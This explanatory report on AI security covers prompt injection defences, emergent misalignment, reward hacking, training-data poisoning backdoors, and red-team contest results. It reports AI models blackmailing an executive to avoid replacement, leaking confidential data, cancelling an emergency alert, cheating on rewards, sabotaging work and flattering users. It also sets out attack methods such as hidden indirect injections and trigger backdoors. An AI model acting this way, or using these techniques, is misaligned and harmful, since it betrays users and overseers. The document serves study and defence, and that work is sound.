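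OpenAI has since used reinforcement learning for the same purpose, with developers' messages as a separate rank between system and user. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) explains how a careless reward can go wrong. A model that ranked the instructions correctly may still fail because the task is too complicated. If another model awards the points, it may misjudge. The model being trained can also learn to collect points by refusing everything. OpenAI therefore wrote exercises so simple that a short program can mark them. In one, a high-ranked message tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no", and a lower-ranked message is designed to make it say something else.

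*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86%. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, scored 97.13% on defense against indirect injection, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

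The training is a real improvement because it makes the right continuation more likely, but it leaves instructions and data in a single sequence of tokens. A parameterised query, by contrast, keeps a name from becoming a command however an attacker phrases it, including in ways nobody has tried. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

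### Source and style

Ye and colleagues examined the internal numbers of several models to see how they represent the source of a text. They took passages of ordinary web text, wrapped each one in every type of source marker, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the marker from those numbers. Because the same passages appeared with every marker, the probe could learn only the marker's effect. They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and labelled them as tool results. On average, the probe still gave these messages a 76–88% probability of being user text and at most a 20% probability of being tool results. The models' internal numbers reflected how the text sounded much more than how it was labelled.

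This affected what the models did. The researchers tried 1,000 times to make an agent send a private file to an outsider, keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most strongly.

Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections by recognising attacks they have seen in training, not by identifying the source of the text. That would explain why a new phrasing so often gets through. It would also make the defence a hindrance to users, because a model that has learned to resist requests to upload files will resist them from its own user too. The conclusion probably goes too far, because they probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion weights, and memory alone does not easily explain why OpenAI's earlier training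 also helped against jailbreaks the model had not been trained on. But their main finding fits Zverev's friendly note, which the model obeyed although the instructions expressly forbade it.

The probe results also matter for control when there is no attacker. The later a passage came in the sequence, the less it registered as part of the system prompt, and extra system markers did not change this. An instruction such as "wait for approval before deleting" may carry less weight if a vendor puts it at the end of a long system prompt.

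Some researchers want to build the separation into the network. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data, so that "summary" in an email has different numbers from "summary" in a system prompt. This improved separation scores even without special safety training. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds signals about rank inside the network as well as at the input. An attacker cannot type either kind of mark. The model still has to learn to use these marks, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the challenge as making such labels effective rather than "merely decorative".

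Pant and colleagues argue that no method of this sort can be perfect while trusted and untrusted text share one pipeline. Part of their proof concerns the best possible guess about a text's source, given the model's internal numbers. If both sources are equally common, the error rate of that guess is

½ × (1 − *D*)

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of numbers are, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. With a *D* of 0.98, even an ideal detector would be wrong 1% of the time.

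The result is narrower than it sounds. Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove that the two sets overlap for the numbers deep inside a network. Their standard of perfection also requires two emails with the same meaning to produce exactly the same probability of every sensitive action. A model would fail if a change of wording raised the chance of a deletion from one in a billion to two in a billion, a difference too small to notice in practice. The proof rules out a guarantee but does not show how often a model will fail. It also does not cover designs that process the two kinds of text separately, block attention between them, or leave decisions about tools to a program outside the model.

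### Whether people are any different

People also mistake information for orders. A clerk who pays a forged invoice has treated incoming mail as an instruction from her employer, and companies have no way to separate instructions from data for a clerk as a parameterised query does for a database. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* accordingly classes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, the security term for manipulating people. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer assumes that some customers will deceive the worker, so its software caps the refund amount.

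Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* illustrates the comparison with a drive-through restaurant. If a customer orders a burger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer, the worker will not hand over the money. The essay attributes this refusal to instinct, social norms and workplace procedures, along with a habit of stopping when something feels wrong. These defences sometimes fail badly, as they did in the 1990s and 2000s when a caller posing as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their employees.

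The clerk can judge a message's source by more than its wording. A letter may imitate her manager's style perfectly, but she knows it came in the post, and she can walk down the corridor and ask. The email assistant has only the source marker, which counted for less than style in the probe experiments, and it can check with the user only if the vendor has built in that step. An attacker who has access to the same model can also practise on it without failed attempts making it more cautious, because it doesn't remember them. OpenAI's own automated attacker, for example, tries a message on a simulated agent and uses the response to revise the message before settling on a final version.

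The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* argues that comparing prompt injection to scams shifts responsibility onto users. Users can learn to spot scams, but only OpenAI can repair its model. That is a fair point about who should be held responsible for the failures, but it doesn't refute the comparison, which supports limiting what an agent can do, much as an employer limits what a clerk can do. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does, but says using one will not always be feasible or affordable.

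### What developers expect

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about the company's AI browser, says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and calls firm guarantees "challenging". OpenAI's aim is a browser agent that users can trust as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, was no more hopeful at a conference in June 2026. He blamed the single token sequence and the lack of any reliable way to enforce priorities within it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. Schneier on Security, however, says nobody yet knows how much of the weakness is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way developers train them.

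The strongest evidence for optimism comes from Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Claude Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 test scenarios. Even if the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the statistical rule of three. It also depended on two safeguards around the model, one that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them, attackers succeeded 3.7% of the time.

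## Experiments and product updates in which small changes had wide effects

Developers keep changing an AI product after its release. They train the model on new examples, adjust its rewards or edit its system prompt. They usually want to improve one thing, but sometimes they unintentionally change other behaviour too. Researchers have studied this mostly with deliberately bad training data or staged situations, so their experiments are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does. In 2025, OpenAI and xAI each made a change that had unintended effects in a product the public was using.

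### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers intended. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

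They trained two other groups of models for comparison. One saw the same requests answered with secure code. The other saw the same insecure answers, but the users had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggested that it mattered whether the user had asked for the flaws, because someone who slips them into another person's program unasked is probably malicious. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

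Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause. They found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance misaligned it even more than insecure code did, while correct advice on the same subjects did not misalign it. They then compared the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. One pattern, which normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, had become more active in every misaligned model. Adding this pattern to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

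The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. A malicious character would give bad answers, so training can fit the examples by making that character more prominent, which also brings out its other habits. This would also explain why training on the teaching examples did less harm.

The effects of fine-tuning also depend on the starting model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A company that fine-tunes another company's model may therefore run into weaknesses that come from earlier training it had no part in.

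### Repairs that hide the fault

The damage at first looked easy to undo. After Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code with about 120 examples of secure code, it gave almost no misaligned answers. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the subject was different.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt such quick cures. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen model alternately on risky and sound financial advice. Forty sound examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the repaired model again. The result shows that a cure can depend on something as superficial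 as the length of the answers, though it may not hold everywhere, because the researchers worked mainly with one model and used another model to judge the answers.

A repair can also leave a fault that the usual tests don't detect. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several repairs both with the standard questions and with the same questions plus a cue that resembled the training data. For models trained on insecure code, the cue could be an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. For models trained on the teaching examples, it was a statement that the answer was for a class. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

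| Model and training | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with ordinary chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good examples | close to 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | close to 0% | 7.1% |

The last row weakens one of the original controls, because GPT-4.1 learned something bad from teaching examples that had looked harmless. GPT-4o hardly did, with a rate of 0.3% under the same cue, and models trained on secure code stayed close to zero throughout.

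The remedies still helped, and ten thousand good examples left very little misalignment even with the cue. But mixing bad data with good, which happens whenever a few bad examples slip into a large training set, mostly changed where the misalignment appeared. Even 5% insecure code produced some misalignment when the cue was present. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the pattern linked to dubious characters was more active at 5% bad data, although their models still scored 0% for misalignment on ordinary questions. The activations may have reflected a fault that the questions did not detect.

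### Learning to cheat

Reinforcement learning can reward cheating without anyone intending it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. In one experiment, described in The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pre-trained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and in separate tests it also deceived people, sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users, although nobody had rewarded it for any of these.

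Three measures reduced the spread: preventing the model from cheating, giving it more varied safety training afterwards, and telling it during training that cheating was allowed, which is called inoculation prompting. Strict instructions against cheating, by contrast, made sabotage and lying more likely. A model that earns rewards by cheating despite a ban may learn that it should disobey, whereas a model with permission to cheat is still following instructions.

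Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its own models. Dubiński and colleagues found that the instruction used in training can later become a cue for misaligned behavior. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to answer falsely. When they repeated the instruction later, 11.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own false answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so inoculation prompting probably works better in practice than in the simplest experiments. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that ordinary safety training left some misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts.

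Learning to cheat does not always lead to misalignment this broad. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on real coding problems scored 0% on their test of broad misalignment, though the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Attempts in 2026 to reproduce Anthropic's finding on open models also had mixed results. In one set of experiments, models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families learned to cheat reliably, but wider misalignment varied greatly between models and training runs, and much of it came from a single test of whether a model would frame a colleague. In another set, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b discovered cheats without hints and also cheated on new coding tasks, but showed almost no other misalignment. Both models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples instead.

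It is therefore uncertain how often cheating makes a model behave worse in other ways. The hints may partly explain the difference, since they can teach a model to treat many separate tricks as one kind of wrongdoing. But narrow cheating can itself be a security problem if the shortcut to a high score involves using somebody else's computer, as it did in some of the 2026 incidents.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

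Outsiders can also make these small changes, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights each.

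The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then a run of random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise, because this behaviour was harmless and easy to measure. To check for it, they compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded.

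The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

The attack takes far fewer documents than people had supposed. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on about 260 billion tokens. A share of 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length the researchers used. The 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, which is 0.00016% of the total. If a developer doubles its training data, an attacker has more places to publish and doesn't need to write any more documents.

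In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor more dangerous than one that produces gibberish. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test.

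These experiments did not attack a finished product. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and those with the gibberish backdoor did not receive the long post-training that a real assistant does. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted habit of switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues also left open whether planting more complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in a particular situation, takes more documents.

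Even so, the result changes what a developer has to check. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model, a minor website or a single dishonest contractor could matter, and a developer can't concentrate on its largest data sources as it could if poisoning required a fixed share of the data. Earlier work cited by Souly and colleagues estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The documents in these experiments would be conspicuous to anyone who read them, unlike the cryptographic backdoors that a dishonest supplier can hide in a model's weights. But no one reads 260 billion tokens, and a careful attacker would not fill the documents with gibberish. The email assistant's vendor is even less able to check for poisoning, because it rents its model and usually can't inspect the training data at all.

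### Blackmail and leaks in invented companies

The experiments described so far changed how models were trained. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic took models that companies had already released and changed only the situation. They placed each model in a fictional company as an agent that could read and send email, and gave it a reason to act against its employer.

In one scenario, the model learned that it was about to be replaced and that the man responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models differed much more in a second scenario, where they could leak confidential information to a competitor. According to LawAI, Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaked it in 4% of runs and GPT-4o in 6%, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Google's Gemini models did so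 in 99% or 100%. In a third, deliberately extreme scenario, the model could cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die. MIRI quotes the researchers' finding that most models were willing to do this.

Critics object that the scenarios were contrived, and Anthropic itself called the lethal one "extremely contrived". The researchers designed the scenarios so that the model could keep its place or reach its goal only by doing harm, and they gave it easy access to the incriminating secret. They also refined their prompts until they worked on one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 96% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often an office's email assistant would blackmail anyone.

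The objection does not invalidate the results, though. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi quotes the researchers as saying that the prompts they had refined for Claude worked unchanged on models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, which suggests they had not merely found a quirk of one model. They also asked Claude whether each scenario was real. It blackmailed in 55% of the runs it classified as real and in 6.5% of those it classified as tests. We would expect the opposite if Claude had been playing along with an obviously fictional plot. However, a model's reports about its own beliefs are weak evidence, and the runs that seemed more real may have differed in other ways.

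The researchers said they hadn't seen such behaviour in real use because agents at the time had limited permissions. Many could read email but not send it, or needed a person's approval before acting. Such limits would have prevented the leak in the second scenario, whatever the model was inclined to do.

Anthropic later attributed the behaviour mainly to pre-training. According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, the company thinks its model learned the role from internet text, including science fiction, that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. The suggested remedy is more training on invented stories in which an AI behaves ethically. Anthropic's explanation resembles Wang and colleagues' account of insecure code, since in both cases the model seems to have learned a character from text it was trained on and later acted it out. It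 is harder to test, because nobody can easily retrain a large model without the stories and compare it with the original.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI intended the update to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. But the model became markedly sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

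A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was probably part of the cause. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. Some outsiders also suspected the system prompt. Fortune (2025) describes a hacker who claimed to have extracted the updated model's hidden prompt. He compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback and found differences that could have contributed.

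OpenAI had tested the combined model too. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the company's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although flattery was against its own published specification for the model. A few expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and now calls that the wrong decision. The company failed to predict the problem, but it also gave too little weight to some of the evidence it had.

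OpenAI found the fault by watching how people used the product. By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a release.

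OpenAI corrected the problem quickly because it still had a version whose behaviour it knew. It could go back to that version without repairing the new weights or knowing exactly which reward had caused the trouble. By contrast, the fondness for goblins took months to trace, and by then it had spread into the training of the next model.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025 followed a change to the software and instructions around the model. In a statement quoted by KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot. For the 16 hours the update was active, old code in it made Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including those with extremist views. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that an outdated instruction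 had accidentally been included in the system prompt and led Grok to mirror the tone and context of those posts.

Grok was replying in public, so the problem was visible without a special test. xAI removed the old code, reorganised the system and apologised. By then Turkey had blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdogan, as Maginative reports.

A week later the company was fixing related faults in the newer Grok 4. According to xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had no surname, so when asked for one it searched the internet and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The first episode had therefore helped to cause the second, because the model could now read about its earlier behaviour. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 also looked up what Musk or xAI had said, which is why the company added the instruction against doing so.

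xAI said that the July fault was independent of the underlying language model, whereas Musk had complained of problems in the model itself. Both may be partly right. One of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments used a system prompt much like the one that The Decoder describes: it told the model not to worry about offending people and to reflect the tone of a post. The prompt caused no misalignment in the ordinary GPT-4.1, or in a copy trained on secure code. It caused a great deal in copies that had learned from insecure code under an inoculation prompt. That is not evidence about how xAI trained Grok. But it does mean that an instruction can be harmless with one model and dangerous with another, and that removing the instruction leaves whatever made the second model react to it.

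### From strange behaviour to a breach

By the usual definitions, OpenAI's sycophantic update and Grok's posts were failures of control rather than security breaches, because neither disclosed anyone's files. In Grok's case, text from strangers was steering the model. The same weakness would be more serious in an assistant with access to private email, where it would leave users exposed to prompt injection.

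The answers about enslaving humanity are also weak evidence about the risk of breaches. Betley and colleagues mostly measured their model's answers, and a model can give an appalling answer without opening a file. The insecure code was the more direct danger. A programmer who installed it would create a hole that an attacker could use later, even if the model's answers on every other subject were polite.

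Poisoning has the clearest connection to security because the attacker chooses the trigger. Like the backdoor in the bank's loan classifier, one that made an assistant forward mail could stay hidden through ordinary tests and normal use until the attacker sent an email containing the trigger. Souly and colleagues have shown that a small number of documents can plant simple behaviour, but not yet that a small number can plant a mail-forwarding backdoor.

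The leaks in Lynch and colleagues' scenario would be breaches of confidentiality if they happened in a real company. They needed no attacker, but the model had to have both access to secrets and permission to send them. Given the range from 4% to 100%, a vendor that rents its model may find that its assistant becomes much more or less likely to leak when the supplier replaces the model, even if the assistant's permissions and system prompt stay the same. The vendor would have to repeat its security tests after every such change, including those the supplier describes as minor.

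## How often attacks succeed in contests and on shipped products

A language model can mistake a stranger's text for an instruction because it processes all text as one sequence. The best figures on how often this happens come from public contests in which people compete for money to make AI agents misbehave. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated aim. Researchers have also attacked products already on sale to find out whether the weaknesses seen in simulated companies exist in real ones.

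### The 2025 contest

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, held a month-long contest with $171,800 in prizes. The sponsors included the UK government's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

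The organisers wrote 44 scenarios. Each gave an agent a job, some simulated tools and a set of rules, and gave contestants a goal. In one, contestants had to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. In another, they had to get a shopping agent to buy a gun, although it had information that its user was 14. Contestants did not know which model they were attacking. An AI judge ruled on each claimed success, and human experts could review appeals.

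Direct attacks, in which contestants wrote to the agent as its user, succeeded 5.7% of the time, and indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time. For forbidden actions, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones, and for leaks of confidential information they were 7.8% and 29.8%. An office's email assistant is mainly exposed to indirect attacks.

Zou and colleagues calculated these percentages by dividing successes by user sessions, and a contestant could make several attempts in one session. The 27.1% is therefore not the chance that any single planted message works. The overall success rate per attempt was about 3.4% (62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), which is lower than even the direct rate.

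Contestants repeatedly got every model to misbehave, in every way the contest asked for. The researchers then ran 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario. Attackers who can reuse other people's best attacks succeed far more often than the average contestant.

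### Harm that the user does not see

A later Gray Swan contest covered only indirect attacks and made them harder to carry out. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, explain that an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. To succeed, a fake marketing email has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

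In three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The overall rate of 3.2% is not comparable with the 27.1% from the first contest a year earlier, because the second contest counted attempts instead of sessions and used different models and tasks.

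The secrecy requirement also lowers the figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and kept it out of its reply in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 concealed the action in only about 24% of the cases where it took it, so its 0.5% success rate implies that it took the action in around 2% of attempts. A user who reads the reply might catch the other cases, but that wouldn't undo harm already done, such as forwarding a contract to a stranger.

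Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools, such as email or shopping functions, at a rate of 4.82%. The rate was 3.13% for agents that used a computer by screen, mouse and keyboard, and 2.51% for coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real coding sessions, which may resemble the data used in safety training. If so, the other agents may look somewhat weaker than they are because their scenarios were partly simulated.

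### Capable models and robust models

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to resist attacks slightly better, but with so few models the correlation of −0.31 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

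The link between capability and robustness was clearer among one developer's models. Attack success rates fell from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Zou and colleagues found a weaker pattern in 2025. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly more robust. More time to reason made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

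The most likely explanation is that robustness depends mostly on how a developer trains its models. This is fairly encouraging about control, since it means developers can improve robustness by working on it. But the email assistant's vendor can't assume that the model that writes the best replies is also the safest one for handling email from strangers.

Models from different companies also share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker therefore gains more by practising on a strong model than on a weak one.

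One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the organisers' 41 scenarios. The researchers take this as a sign of a weakness in how models generally learn to follow instructions. Some of the overlap may also have arisen because contestants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Either way, if a vendor switches suppliers after an attack, the same email may work on the new model.

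### The attacker's advantages

Dziemian and colleagues warn that their set-up favours the attacker. Contestants saw the whole conversation before they wrote anything, knew exactly which action they had to bring about, and could try again after seeing the agent's response, whereas a stranger who emails an office knows much less. The organisers also asked suppliers to switch off the filters normally used with some of the models, and most models ran without writing out their reasoning first. Such reasoning may help, since the rerun attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 30% of the time with it and 35% without it.

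The researchers therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single exchange. That holds for the attacker's knowledge but not for the attacker's skill. The average includes everyone's failed attempts, including those of beginners, and a few contestants produced a large share of the successes. So a skilled attacker could do better than 0.5% against Opus 4.5, even with less information than the contestants had.

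### What repetition adds

An attacker can try more than once. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At Opus 4.5's 0.5% attack success rate, an attacker would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 1,000. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker could send enough of them to be nearly certain of success even at this low rate.

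But real attempts are probably not independent, and several tests can be used to check this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports one in which Gray Swan used attacks it rated very strong. VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the developer's own report on its tests of the model, describes a test in which an automated attacker made 200 attempts on Claude Opus 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios. The last column of the table applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

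| Model | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 27 of 40 scenarios | 99.6% |

The formula comes close for ten attempts but is badly wrong for 100 or more. The 2026 contest fits this pattern. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 per scenario if spread evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, contestants should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13.

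The main reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success at one office in ten and no chance at the other nine. The average is still 0.5%. But an attacker who picks an office at random and attacks it 100 times succeeds only about 10% of the time, and 900 more attempts add almost nothing. The formula overstates what repetition achieves whenever it uses an average rate across targets with fixed differences in difficulty.

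Attackers can also reuse what they learn. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A contestant might need hundreds of attempts to find such a message, but the next person to use it has at least an even chance of success. Contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas, since successes kept rising roughly in step with attempts until the contest ended.

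Attack results are not independent across customers either. Suppose an attacker sends one email to 1,000 offices that use the same assistant, and such emails succeed 0.5% of the time on average. If each office's result were independent, the attacker could expect about five breaches and would almost never get none. Now suppose instead that one email in 100 works half the time wherever it goes, and the rest never work. The expected number of breaches per email is still five, but 99 emails out of 100 breach nobody and the other one breaches about 500 offices. The vendor can then see a long run of failed attacks and wrongly conclude that its product is safe.

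These figures don't include the risk of being noticed, which Anthropic points out grows with every further attempt. That risk matters more to a thief who wants one particular company's files than to one who sends the same message to many targets and takes whatever comes back.

### Rates in late 2026

*Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), reported in November 2025 that attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. Developers have made a good deal of progress since. Several now report results on a Gray Swan benchmark that reuses about 1,800 attacks from Gray Swan's contests. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios. The figures come from Anthropic's card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in September.

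| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

On a single attempt, 0.1% of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, most of the other companies' models in its comparison had attack success rates between 24% and 53% within 15 attempts. The set-ups differed slightly. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, tested Astra with safeguards on, and may or may not have had other companies' safeguards in place.

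These rates depend heavily on the attacks chosen. Two months earlier, on a previous version of the benchmark, Opus 5 scored 2.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). Both rates rose after Gray Swan added newer attacks and scenarios. Opus 4.5 is an even clearer case. Attackers succeeded against it 0.5% of the time in the contest, 2.5% with the rerun attacks and 4.7% in the test with very strong attacks. A buyer who sees a single percentage in an advertisement should ask which attacks it refers to.

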